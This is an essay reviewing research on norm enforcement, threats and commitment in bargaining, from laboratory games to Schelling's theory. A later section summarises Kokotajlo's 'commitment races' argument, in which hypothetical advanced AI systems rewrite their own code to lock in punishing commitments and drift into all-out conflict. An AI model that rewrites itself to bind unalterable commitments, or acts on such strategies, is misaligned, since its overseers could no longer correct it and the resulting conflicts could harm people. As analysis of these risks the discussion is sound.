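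Another 115 people then judged how socially appropriate each contribution was, with a $10 bonus for matching the most common answer. The bonus encouraged them to report what they thought others believed instead of their own opinions. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate, although in the harmful version it was the best choice for the group. Some participants first saw the record of a real group that had been able to punish, and those who saw more punishment more strongly condemned giving nothing.

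This is good evidence that people will pay to enforce a norm that harms their group, but weaker evidence that they would enforce a norm regardless of its content. Putting money in the pot helped the other three players, so the students may have been applying an ordinary rule about generosity or fairness in a setting where it happened to be wasteful. The 2024 experimental paper *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* also counts against the broader claim, because an arbitrary custom depends on people punishing nonconformity itself.

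The students also had little reason to fear punishment for failing to punish, because the computer gave players new labels in every round and did not reveal who had punished whom. *Punishment*, a review from 2019, notes that people in laboratories will pay to punish even when nobody is watching and they will never meet the target again. The endless need to punish those who fail to punish may therefore be less of a problem for humans than for the calculating players of the folk theorem. This willingness to punish makes harmful norms easier to sustain as well as helpful ones.

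Some people punish those who help them, as the prisoners do. *Anti-social Punishment* describes experiments by Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter, who ran the same kind of game in many societies. In some societies, participants punished cooperators so heavily that the ability to punish no longer improved cooperation. Such punishment was almost unknown in the Western groups but common in Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Greece, and it was more frequent where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weaker.

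### Enforcing a rule one dislikes

A norm can persist after most people stop believing in it. Abbink and colleagues note that people who reject a norm may still follow it because they want others to see them doing the right thing. It is less obvious why they would also punish someone else for breaking it.

In 2009 the sociologists Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy argued that enforcing a norm is a way to look sincere. Anyone can comply out of fear, so a person who wants to pass for a true believer has to criticise those who don't comply. In their experiments, people tasted wine or judged an academic text after seeing others' opinions. Those who had gone along with the group under social pressure then publicly criticised a lone dissenter. In a further experiment, observers took such criticism as a sign of real conviction.

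This can make a norm look far more popular than it is. Each person sees the others enforcing it, concludes that they believe in it, and enforces it too. In that case, people may be able to escape just by learning what the others think, whereas Taylor's prisoners already know that everyone would rather be cooler. The experiments involved opinions with almost nothing at stake, so they show that false enforcement happens but not how many real customs depend on it.

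### Pledging together

Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, partly because a girl with natural feet had poor marriage prospects. A family that stopped on its own would have harmed its daughter's chances without changing the custom. From the 1870s, reformers founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons gave the unbound daughters someone to marry. In one rural county south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from about 99 percent around 1890 to almost none by 1919.

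The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that these pledges worked by letting many families change at once, and that the same method could end female genital cutting. The next year, after taking classes run by the organisation Tostan, women in the Senegalese village of Malicounda Bambara publicly declared they would stop cutting their daughters. Thousands of communities have since made similar declarations.

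In thermostat terms, a pledge gathers enough rebels to make rebellion worthwhile. Everyone also learns from it that they can expect less punishment from now on, much as each gang learns from a public police warning that its rivals have heard it too. But a family that secretly wants to continue can still sign. A pledge is most believable when keeping it is in the signer's interest once the others have signed, as it was for families who had to find husbands for unbound daughters.

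The evidence that pledges caused these changes is not very strong. Footbinding also faced government bans and criticism from missionaries and Chinese reformers. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argued in 2017 that it declined largely because factory-made cloth destroyed the value of the handwork that girls with bound feet did at home. In Senegal, evaluations found less cutting in villages that had taken part, but those villages were not chosen at random. The programme also included long courses on health and human rights, and these may have changed people's behaviour, rather than the pledge. Much of the evidence also comes from parents' own reports, and parents had a reason to hide cutting after Senegal outlawed it in 1999.

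A 2015 study of 45 communities in Sudan by Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and colleagues casts doubt on the theory. If families cut their daughters mainly because their neighbours did, nearly all families in a community should do it, or nearly none. But the rates varied smoothly across communities, and families that did it lived among families that didn't. Neighbours may still have had some influence, and other regions may differ. But where parents continue because they believe in the practice, a public pledge will mainly recruit those who were ready to stop anyway, and the rest will need persuading.

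## Experiments that give bargainers a weapon

Taylor's prisoners can hurt one another but cannot offer a deal, whereas most real opponents can bargain. In 1960 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss used a game about trucks to test how weapons affect bargaining. They found that weapons made it go worse, although a weapon might have helped by giving both sides a reason to settle.

### Two trucks and one lane

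In one experiment, pairs of women who worked for the Bell Telephone company ran two imaginary trucking firms, Acme and Bolt. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Resource Dilemma Games* (2016), each firm started with $4 and earned 60 cents a trip, minus one cent for every second the trip took. The trucks travelled in opposite directions along a main road with a stretch too narrow for both, and if they met there, one had to back up. Each firm also had a long road to itself, but lost 10 cents on every trip along it. The sensible solution was to take turns on the main road.

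Some pairs played without gates. In others, Acme had a gate on the main road that it could close against Bolt, or each firm had a gate to close against the other. Sixteen pairs played each version for 20 trips. These are their average total earnings, rounded to the nearest cent:

| | Acme | Bolt | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | $1.22 | $0.81 | $2.03 |
| Only Acme has a gate | −$1.19 | −$2.87 | −$4.06 |
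| Both have gates | −$4.07 | −$4.69 | −$8.75 |

A pair that always took the long roads would have lost $4. Pairs with two gates lost more than twice that, which works out to about 82 seconds a trip, compared with 70 on the long road. But many pairs with gates improved with practice.

Bolt did worse with a gate of its own than when only Acme had one, and Acme did worse with the only gate than when neither player had one. So either player would probably have gained by having her gate taken away before the game, whereas in the patent quarrel a firm that disarmed alone would suffer for it. But the players weren't offered that choice, and leaving a gate open is less reassuring than not having one, because the other player knows it can close at any moment.

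Players were tempted to use the gates because doing so cost little and sometimes worked. Acme could close its gate, make Bolt back up, then reopen it and drive through. Giving both players gates didn't deter this, because retaliation cost the victim only a cent a second, and once both gates were shut, each player could hope that the other would give in first.

Deutsch and Krauss also thought pride was involved, because giving way to a threat looks weak, especially when the person making it has no special right to be obeyed. *The Face of Bargaining*, from the same line of research, likewise explains its results partly by the players' need to keep "face".

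PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023) describes a follow-up in which letting the players speak through headphones did not raise their earnings. *The Face of Bargaining* reports that requiring them to talk improved results only in pairs where one player had a gate. Perhaps a player who has no gate can agree to wait without seeming to have lost a fight. In a later study, Krauss and Deutsch had more success coaching players to make proposals fair to both.

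### What the critics found

The money was imaginary, so the players may have cared more about beating each other than about their earnings. In 1966 Philip Gallo had students play a similar game for real money, and they cooperated much more than students playing for imaginary money.

The psychologist Harold Kelley pointed out that closing a gate both makes a threat and carries it out. Or it may just be a clumsy way of asking to go first, since the players had few other ways to communicate. When he and two colleagues gave players a separate warning signal in 1966, pairs who could threaten did no worse than others, and some used the signal to arrange turns.

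The all-female sample seems to matter less. Mack (1969), in *Personality, Payoff Information, and Behaviour in a Two-Person Bargaining Game*, had 48 pairs of men and 48 pairs of women play a version of the game for 30 rounds, and found no difference between the sexes. Telling players everything about each other's payoffs made no difference either. Mack found links between behaviour and six personality traits, but he tested 53 traits against several measures of behaviour, so chance could easily have produced that many.

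Giving Bolt a gate when Acme already has one both increases the total power to do harm and makes the players equal. Lawler (1992), in *Power Processes in Bargaining*, argues that early work on threats often failed to separate these two changes, which may have opposite effects.

These experiments suggest that people with little at stake will often use an ambiguous weapon when using it does them little harm, and that giving their opponent the same weapon may not stop them. This is a narrower conclusion than the usual one, that threats ruin negotiations.

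### A weapon that no selfish player would use

Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024), in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, tested a weapon that always hurt its user. Two strangers had 60 seconds to divide 100 tokens and could communicate only by sending each other offers online. They could not choose an exactly even split. If they failed to agree, each received a fallback payment of 30 to 60 tokens. Both knew these payments, called the disagreement point, in advance.

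In some groups, one of the two players could respond to a failed negotiation by firing a "nuclear option". This left the unarmed player with nothing and the armed player with 9 tokens, at least 21 fewer than the fallback. Partners changed every round, and the unarmed players didn't learn whether anyone had fired until the experiment was over, so nobody could earn a reputation for toughness by firing. In another version, the armed player had to activate the weapon before firing it. Activating it during the negotiation made a red frame flash on the other player's screen.

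The 742 participants, all in the United States, were paid for one round chosen at random. In some rounds, a pair would earn more without a deal. If both fallback payments were 60 tokens, for instance, the pair would get 120 without a deal but only 100 to divide with one.

The efficiency score in the table would be 100 percent if every pair made the deals that increased their total and walked away from those that reduced it, and 0 if every pair did the reverse.

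| | No weapon | Weapon available | Weapon needs activating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 62% | 68% | 73% |
| Change in rate of deals that raise the total | – | −1 point | −2 points |
| Change in rate of deals that lower the total | – | +10 points | +24 points |
| Efficiency score | 84% | 57% | 53% |

About 85 percent of armed players never fired their weapon. Players used it in fewer than 3 percent of negotiations, or about one in ten of those that failed. But the possibility that it would be used still pushed people into deals they should have refused.

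When both fallbacks are 60 tokens, an unarmed player who can get 49 tokens from a deal should accept if the chance that refusing leads to firing is above about 18 percent. Before the main experiment, participants put that chance at 17 percent on average across all the cases, and at 24 percent when the weapon needed activating. At the actual average of about 10 percent, refusing would have been worth 54 tokens. Many of the bad deals may therefore have been reasonable responses to an exaggerated fear, which the players could not correct because nobody told them how seldom the weapon was used.

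Armed players gained little from having the weapon. When it was simply available, unarmed players earned an average of 2.5 fewer tokens a round than players in the version without weapons. Armed players earned 0.6 fewer, which could be chance. They got better terms when they made a deal, but they made more deals that shrank the total, and they sometimes fired the weapon.

Heinicke and colleagues conclude that having a nuclear option is not profitable. That is right on average, but when the unarmed player's fallback was 60, the armed player's was 30 and the weapon needed activating, armed players gained 6.7 tokens and their partners lost 9.8. Activating the weapon also seems to have worked as a response to low offers, which rose by about 8 tokens afterwards, although offers tend to rise during a negotiation anyway, so activation can't explain the whole increase. Still, a bargainer who has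 a poor fallback and faces a stubborn opponent may be right to think that a threat will help.

Heinicke and colleagues explain the firing with a model in which some people care about how their share compares with the other player's, and some act on impulse. The model predicts the most firing when the unarmed player has a lot to lose and the armed player has little, and the results broadly fit. Asked why, 29 percent of those who had fired chose retaliation and 22 percent anger, but 26 percent said they were curious. Curiosity presumably matters much less when the weapon could end a marriage or a government.

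A threat may also help create the anger that makes it credible. *Credible Threats* (2025) analyses a player who threatens to punish a rival for entering a market. If the threatener knows that the rival believes the threat, the threatener expects the rival to stay out. Entry is then more frustrating than it would have been without the threat, and the threatener may prefer to punish the rival, even at a loss, rather than share the market. This could explain why people sometimes carry out threats they meant as bluffs.

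### Larger weapons on both sides

Heinicke and colleagues armed only one player in the nuclear experiment because cycles of revenge between two armed players would have been hard to interpret. The most useful evidence on two armed players comes from *Coercive Capability in Conflict* (Lawler, Ford and Blegen, 1988), which reports two bargaining experiments in which both players could threaten and punish each other. The researchers varied how much damage each player could do.

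They were testing two theories. According to *bilateral deterrence* theory, larger weapons on both sides make each side more afraid of retaliation and less likely to expect an attack, so both hold back. According to *conflict spiral* theory, which builds on the trucking game, larger weapons are more tempting to use and make each side expect an attack, so both strike more.

| | Deterrence theory | Spiral theory |
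|---|---|---|
| Equal weapons become larger | Fewer attacks | More attacks |
| Weapons are unequal instead of equal | More attacks | Fewer attacks |

The results supported deterrence theory and mostly contradicted the other theory. In the usual design, as Lawler describes it, two people represented opposing groups and exchanged offers over several rounds, and in each round either could destroy some of the other's resources. The share a weapon could destroy varied, for example from 10 percent in one version to 90 percent in another. Pairs with large, equal weapons used them less and made larger concessions.

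When the weapons were unequal, both players attacked more, and the weaker one attacked about as often as the stronger. According to the theory, the stronger player has less retaliation to fear, while the weaker player expects to be attacked and wants to show that it will resist. This applies only if the weaker player can still do significant damage, because a player with almost no power may give in.

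This result contradicts the trucking game less directly than it seems to, because Deutsch and Krauss compared gates with no gates, while these experiments compared small weapons with large ones. Bargainers might do best with no weapons and still be safer when both have large ones than when both have small ones. In that case, partial disarmament could make things worse, as Schelling found with missiles.

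### When both sides hold back

Suppose a bargainer could gain 8 by using a weapon and thinks there is an even chance that the other side will hit back. If the bargainer would lose 10 from retaliation, the expected loss is 5, so attacking is worthwhile. If larger weapons raise the loss from retaliation to 90, the expected loss is 45, and attacking is worthwhile only if the larger weapon can also force a concession worth more than 45. Larger weapons therefore encourage restraint when they increase the harm from retaliation faster than they increase what an attacker can win.

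The victim must also still be able to retaliate. If the first blow destroys the other side's weapon, making both weapons larger gives each side more reason to strike first, as with the armed neighbours. In Lawler's experiments both players could keep punishing each other, so the restraint he found is closer to the peace between players with equal stocks of rockets.

Even then, restraint may take time to learn. In one of the two studies that Lawler cites for the effect of larger weapons, restraint appeared mainly in the later stages of bargaining, after players had suffered from earlier attacks. Learning this way is tolerable in a laboratory, where an attack takes away a few points, but it is a poor way to learn about weapons that can be used only once. Lawler warns against applying the theory to the arms race, because it assumes that punishments are mild enough to happen repeatedly.

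Anger could make a first attack less likely but the fighting after it worse. If each side believes that the other would retaliate furiously, even when that would hurt it too, both have more reason not to attack. But if one attacks anyway, by accident or on impulse, the same anger makes retaliation more likely. An experiment could test this by giving both players a nuclear option, with real money at stake and a chance to retaliate after the first use.

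## Two negotiators who each rush to commit first

An armed player in the bargaining experiments could always decide not to fire. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up choices of this kind. He imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 but who wants to pay only $16,000. Saying he will not pay more does not convince the seller, who knows that he would. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will lose $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. A seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house.

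The seller can escape by offering the third person a small sum to cancel the bet, pointing out that otherwise she will sell for $16,000 and the third person will get nothing. The bet therefore works only if the third person is hard to reach or never renegotiates.

The seller can also commit herself. Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer who says "$16,000, cross my heart" gets that price, unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart."

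Real negotiators use cruder methods to commit themselves. Union officials who want $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 may stir up their members until they would lose their positions if they accepted much less than $2. Governments may stir up public opinion in a similar way. If both sides do this, neither may be able to retreat, so negotiators who fear a stalemate sometimes agree to keep their talks secret, which prevents either side from staking its reputation on a public demand.

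### Forty or sixty

Suppose two negotiators have 100 units to divide, and each makes one binding demand, for either 40 or 60. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both get what they asked for and share anything left over equally. If both demand 60, the total exceeds 100 and both get nothing. The table shows one negotiator's payoff.

| | The other demands 40 | The other demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
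| **Demand 40** | 50 | 40 |
| **Demand 60** | 60 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other demands 40. Demanding 60 yields 60*p* on average, and demanding 40 yields 50*p* + 40(1 − *p*), or 40 + 10*p*. Demanding 60 yields more only if *p* is above 0.8.

This is a version of Chicken with three equilibria. In two of them, one side gets 60 and the other 40. In the third, each side demands 60 with probability 0.2, so 4 percent of meetings end in ruin because both demand it. Each side then averages 48, less than the 50 it would get if both always asked for 40.

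If the negotiators can choose when to commit, both want to go first, because when one commits to 60 and the other sees it in time, the other does best to accept 40. A negotiator who expects her opponent to commit at noon will plan to commit just before noon. Her opponent expects this and plans to commit earlier still. Each side hurries because it expects the other to, which makes hurrying closer to a strategic complement, whereas demanding 60 is a strategic substitute.

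Hurrying is wasteful if the two sides could use the time. Suppose that 100 units grow by 10 an hour for five hours while both sides study the problem, and that the first to commit gets 60 percent. If both wait and share equally, each gets 75. But a side that expects the other to commit after five hours would get only 60 units by waiting, and could get 84 by committing after four. The other side can reason the same way and plan to commit after three. This continues until both want to commit at the start, when the winner gets only 60.

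The danger grows when a commitment binds before the other side can see it. Schelling imagines people who bargain by letter, where a demand becomes binding when its writer signs it. If both sign before the other's letter arrives, their demands collide and there is no deal. In the 40/60 game, suppose that a negotiator who waits gets 50 if the other doesn't sign a demand for 60, and 40 if the other does. Signing a demand for 60 is worthwhile only if the chance of a collision is below 20 percent. But if she is sure that the other will sign later if she doesn't, waiting is worth only 40, and she should sign as long as the chance of a collision is below one third. Expecting the other to hurry can therefore make her accept a greater risk of ending with no deal.

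Schelling noticed that a negotiator may benefit from being unable to receive letters. If the other side knows its demand cannot reach her, it knows it can prevent a stalemate only by holding back.

### Why both sides may try

People often learn how hard it is to back down from a demand only after making it. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, built this uncertainty into the first formal model of Schelling's argument. Two negotiators make demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns the penalty it would face for backing down, then either holds firm or accepts the other's offer. If both hold firm, both get nothing.

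*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) gives a simpler version, in which backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole prize. Suppose the probability of the high cost, *q*, is 20 percent, the prize is 100, and both negotiators plan to ask for 50. One of them considers asking for 60.

If it turns out that she can back down without penalty, she will. She then gets 50 if the other negotiator holds firm and 55 if he backs down too, for an average of 54. (When both back down, each gets what the other offered plus half of what remains.) If she is stuck with her demand, she gets 60 when he can back down and nothing when he can't, for an average of 48. Across both possibilities, she gets an average of 52.8 by demanding 60, which is more than 50, so two demands of 50 are not an equilibrium.

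Dutta proves that every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement when *q* is below one half. For any *q*, there is also an equilibrium in which the two sides make incompatible demands and both get nothing with probability *q*². In the example, that probability is 4 percent.

The economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker conclusion in *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), where negotiators can make irrevocable commitments at a small cost. Either one side takes everything or, if the two behave alike, they probably fail to agree. In a version published in 2008, attempts to commit can fail, which leads both sides to demand everything.

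A calculation shows why. Suppose that an attempt to commit succeeds half the time and costs almost nothing, and that negotiators who are not committed share 100 equally. Since the chance of success doesn't depend on the size of the demand, anyone who tries may as well demand the whole 100. These are one side's average payoffs:

| | The other doesn't try | The other tries |
|---|---|---|
| **Don't try** | 50 | 25 |
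| **Try** | 75 | 37.5 |

Trying to commit is better whatever the other side does, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both sides try, and a quarter of negotiations collapse. If commitments never failed, a side would gain nothing by trying when the other also tried, and the game would be closer to Chicken. A slightly unreliable way of committing can therefore be worse than a perfect one, because each side can hope that only the other's attempt will fail.

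Dutta shows how much this result depends on the assumption that a greedier demand is just as likely to succeed. In another version of his model, the penalty for backing down can be any size, and both sides learn roughly what penalty each would face before they decide whether to hold firm. A greedier demand then gives the opponent more reason to hold firm, so it is less likely to succeed. Disagreement disappears if both sides face the same penalty, or if their penalties are independent and high ones are common enough.

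Dutta's example is the dispute between India's government and the campaigner Anna Hazare over an anti-corruption bill. Neither side knew at first how the public would react. The rallies and polls that followed showed everyone that Hazare had far more to lose by retreating, and the government backed down.

According to *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, groups that need unanimous agreement can always end up in a wasteful equilibrium of rival commitments, whereas under any majority rule every equilibrium is efficient. This is probably because a majority can leave a stubborn member out of the deal, which two negotiators cannot do. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), two sides make commitments that wear off at random and that they can renew, which leads to a war of attrition.

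### What people do when demands bind

People in laboratory experiments are less aggressive than these models predict. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested Schelling's idea that ignorance can be an advantage. Students at the University of Copenhagen played 15 rounds in pairs. In each round, player A demanded a share of 100 points, then player B did the same. If the demands totaled more than 100, both got nothing.

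A selfish B who sees A's demand will take whatever is left, so A can ask for nearly everything. In one version, with 72 students, B could prevent this by choosing in advance not to see the demand, and A knew what B had chosen. The agreement rates in the table come from Poulsen (2007), *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, an earlier report of the same experiment.

| | B looks | B refuses to look |
|---|---|---|
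| A's average demand | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| A's average earnings | 45.9 | 46.1 |
| B's average earnings | 31.2 | 46.3 |
| Meetings that ended in agreement | 76% | 93% |

Fewer than 40 percent of B players refused to look in the first round, but more than 85 percent refused by the end. When A couldn't see B's choice, only 18 percent refused on average. The students therefore seem to have learned over several rounds that ignorance helps only if the other side knows about it. *Strategic commitment to forgo information* (2025) likewise found that people turn down free information because doing so can make their partner more cooperative.

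Refusing to look put the players back on equal terms, and nearly 90 percent of A players then asked for exactly half. The experiment is weaker evidence about commitments that would give one side an advantage.

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, studied such commitments by having 288 students in Jena play 16 rounds, each with a new partner. Player A proposed how to divide €12, and player B set the smallest share B would accept. If they failed to agree, A got €2 and B got nothing. In one version, B could first visibly commit to rejecting anything below a chosen amount. In another, both players could commit at the same time.

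Selfish B players who understood their advantage would have committed to €10. None did, and the average commitment was about €6.40. When both sides could commit, nearly all players eventually chose €5 or €6, and almost every late negotiation ended in a deal. By the end, agreement was 26 percentage points more likely than without commitments if both sides could commit, and 21 points more likely if only B could. B's earnings rose from about €3.60 to about €6, while A's hardly changed.

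People who bargain through agents show similar restraint. Poulsen describes an experiment by Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy in which the person receiving an offer could hire a delegate and set the delegate's pay. A contract that paid the delegate only for winning nearly the whole sum would have forced the other side to concede. No receiver wrote such a contract, but using delegates still raised the receivers' share from 39 to 49 percent.

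This is good evidence that the power to commit need not cause ruin, and in Jena it even prevented some failures. But both players wanted the same thing, money, and could easily see that half was fair. They could also learn over repeated rounds, unlike negotiators who can bind themselves only once. When both sides could commit in Jena, the agreement rate rose by about two percentage points a round, so the early rounds had many more failures.

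### The commitment races problem

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo considers what might happen among advanced AI systems that can bind themselves more firmly than people can. He begins with agents that judge their options only by expected consequences and don't care how those options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless it expects that doing so would invite too many more threats. Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies and cowards. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other.

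He counts an agent as committing "first" if the other agent learns of its commitment before choosing, even if the other agent chooses earlier in time. Suppose engineers finish one AI system in 2030 and another in 2040. If the 2030 system predicts what the 2040 system will demand and adjusts its plans to accommodate that demand, the 2040 system has in effect gone first.

This gives an agent a reason to stop learning. If it learns what another agent has committed to, it may yield, so it does better to commit before finding out. The students in Copenhagen did the same, but they already knew that half was a sensible demand. An agent that stops learning too early may not know what the other side could accept.

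In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each think for a while about this danger and then change their own code to resist bullying and punish it heavily. They have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into all-out war.

He suggests that one negotiator might use the *Nash bargaining solution* as its standard of fairness, and the other the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*. The first picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The second makes each side's gain proportional to the largest gain it could have hoped for.

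Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units. The first can use all of them, but the second can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each agent 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, because the first can use twice as much. If the first agent insists on 67 and the second on 50, each believing that its own demand is fair and that the other is bullying it, their demands exceed the total by 17.

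One of the three objections Kokotajlo answers is that such capable systems would foresee the disaster and choose better commitments. He replies that the pressure to commit early makes them choose while they still know too little. He compares this to the centipede game, in which players do better the longer they both wait, but each gains by stopping just before the other. The example of the growing prize has the same structure.

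Another objection is that threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI systems might be worse. By changing its own code, an AI could bind itself for life, which people can rarely do. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, but she couldn't bind herself to do it. Other agents may also find an AI's commitments easier to believe, and some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against. Reputation may restrain them less, because a single threat could be so devastating that future dealings hardly matter, or because an AI may not expect to meet other powerful agents. He adds that people do fight ruinous wars, especially where nobody enforces the law, and that we should want AI to be less inclined to do this than we are.

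The last objection is that an AI gullible enough to rush into commitments would fall for other urgent but silly arguments too, and so would be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it.

Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a serious problem. The most doubtful part of his argument is that capable agents would give in so readily, since people often don't. In the version of the Copenhagen experiment where B always saw A's demand, 70 percent of B players who faced a demand for 80 points asked for more than the remaining 20, which left both players with nothing. Bullies have little to gain from someone known to behave like this, and many people who study the problem think that a rational agent would ignore commitments aimed at exploiting it. But the two AI systems in Kokotajlo's example had also decided to resist bullying, and their different standards led to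 war.

### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence, disputes the idea that agents have to hurry. It argues that the only important deadline comes when an agent looks at the other's commitment, and that until then the agent can think for as long as it likes. Both sides would commit without looking, and a sensible agent would choose a demand likely to be compatible with the other's.

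The post also proposes a graded penalty for overlapping demands. In its example, each side demands 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys anything the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each penalty increases the other, and both sides end up with 47 percent instead of nothing.

The same rule would leave each side with 20 units if both demanded 60 in the 40/60 game. This makes collisions less harmful but the higher demand more tempting. Demanding 60 would be the better choice whenever the other side asked for 40 with probability above two thirds, down from four fifths. In the equilibrium where both sides randomize, collisions would rise from 4 to 11 percent of meetings, and average payoffs would fall from 48 to about 46.7. Graded penalties therefore suit agents that collide by mistake better than agents that gamble on the other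 giving way.

The post's writer later found what may be a fatal flaw in the claim about hurrying. An agent that refuses to give in could make an exception for opponents that committed before they could have known about it, avoiding pointless fights without having encouraged those opponents. But if agents make such exceptions, committing early and in ignorance becomes a winning move again. The writer also came to doubt that an intelligent agent could think carefully about what to demand without imagining its opponent accurately enough to be influenced by the opponent's threats.

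### A waiting period before commitments bind

In Schelling's example of bargaining by letter, both sides can get stuck because a demand becomes binding before the other side hears about it. A mandatory delay would reverse that order. For example, a shared registry could publish every commitment immediately but make it binding only an hour later, and let the negotiator who made it withdraw it before then.

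At 12:01 one negotiator registers a demand for 60. At 12:02 the other also demands 60, without having seen the first demand. Both now have most of an hour to notice the clash. Under the registry's rules, only the later negotiator may make a final decision that depends on the earlier one's, so the second can promise to drop to 40 if the first stands firm. The first stands firm, and they get 60 and 40 instead of nothing. They submit their final decisions sealed, because otherwise each could try to win by being the first to show that it would not withdraw, and the race would start again.

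The hour also gives them time to find a deal that both prefer. But they still have to race to register first. The second negotiator may also hold firm anyway, to build a reputation or because it hopes the first will back down.

A bigger problem is that the negotiators could bind themselves outside the registry. Everyone would have to penalize such commitments, and each would rather leave that work to others. A party that is already good at committing also has little reason to join, so it would be easier to set up a registry before anyone knows who will have the advantage. A registry seems practical for software agents that trade on a common platform, but much less so for rival governments. It can't help agents that never communicate and only predict each other's behaviour.

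### Choosing a policy in advance

The other remedy is for agents to be *updateless*. An updateless agent chooses a policy as if it had not yet learned anything about its situation, and follows that policy whatever it learns later. If the policy is to refuse 40, the agent still refuses after discovering that an opponent has locked in a demand for 60. In principle, such an agent has no reason to avoid information.

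Suppose an agent negotiates with opponents over how to split 100. Some opponents accurately predict the agent's policy, demanding 60 if it would give in and accepting an even split if it would not. The rest always demand 60. An agent that always gives in gets 40. An agent that always refuses demands for 60 gets 50 from the opponents who predict its policy and nothing from the others, so refusing is better only if more than 80 percent of opponents predict its policy. The right policy therefore depends on what the agent believed about its opponents before it met any of them.

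Kokotajlo sees updatelessness as part of the race to commit first, since becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. A real agent cannot work out everything that follows from its starting beliefs, so it has to decide how long to think before it fixes its policy. If other agents yield to policies they discover are already fixed, it has a reason to fix its own early.

Defenders of updatelessness reply that an agent can keep improving its policy as it thinks, as long as it judges each new version by the same starting beliefs. It could also choose a policy that treats agents that try to cooperate best, so that others would gain from learning about the policy. Critics answer that beliefs formed before meeting anyone leave out too much about other agents to justify a permanent commitment.

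The critics seem to have the stronger case, at least where an agent can't correct a bad policy later. Two updateless agents that start with different ideas of fairness could still end up in the war that Kokotajlo describes. He resolved to be updateless when he first learned about the concept, but by 2019 he was glad he had not actually been able to commit himself to anything.

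## Refusing unfair demands with a set probability

A negotiator who always accepts unfair offers invites more of them, but one who always refuses gets nothing from anybody who makes them, including people who believe they are being fair. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed accepting an unfair offer just rarely enough that making it has no advantage over making a fair one.

*Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) explains the policy with a standard laboratory game. A proposer suggests how to split $10, and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, but the proposer wants to keep $6. If the responder accepts slightly less than 5/6 of the time, the proposer gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to offer an even split. In Yudkowsky's version, the responder accepts about 83 percent of the time, so the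 proposer averages $4.98 and the responder $3.32.

He later used the rule in a novel, where children divide 12 sweets. If one child keeps 7 and offers 5, the other accepts slightly less than 6/7 of the time. Since 7 × 6/7 is 6, the first child gets slightly less than the fair share of 6 on average. If the first child keeps 8, the other accepts slightly less than 6/8 of the time. The shortfall grows with the demand, so a child who demands more gets slightly less on average.

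The general rule needs three numbers, all of them payoffs to the side making the demand. Let *d* be what it gets if the demand succeeds, *f* what it would get from a fair deal, and *b* what it gets if there is no deal. If the other side accepts with probability *p*, the demand is worth *pd* + (1 − *p*)*b* on average. This is less than *f* when

*p* < (*f* − *b*) / (*d* − *b*).

If failure leaves the demander with nothing, the limit is simply *f*/*d*, which gives the 5/6 and 6/7 above.

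In 2024 Mikhail Samin extended the policy to threats and commitments in general. In his game of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves gets −1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if they crash, each gets −100. The fair arrangement is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver 2 on average. If one driver has committed to going straight, the other should swerve with a probability just below (2 + 100)/(5 + 100), or about 97 percent. At exactly 97 percent, the committed driver averages 1.85, less than the 2 from the coin toss. The other driver averages about −4, which is worse than the −1 from always swerving but much better than the −100 from never swerving.

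Cruder rules also remove the reward for greed. One of Samin's readers suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share offered, so an offer of $4 out of $10 is accepted 40 percent of the time. The proposer still does best by offering half, but many more deals fail than under Yudkowsky's rule. An offer of $1 is accepted 10 percent of the time under the reader's rule and about 55 percent of the time under Yudkowsky's.

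Yudkowsky's first version, from 2013, did not use randomness. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, two players face four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. Suppose one player demands a deal worth 14 to itself and 9 to the other. The other player should refuse, and should also refuse a deal worth 13 to the demander and 11 to itself. It can safely accept a deal worth 11 to the demander and 10 to itself, because the demander then gets less than the fair 12. This works only if such a deal exists. When two people split a fixed sum, no split is worse for both than an even one unless they throw money away, but refusing at random can produce an outcome that is worse for both on average.

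### Why nobody would need to hurry

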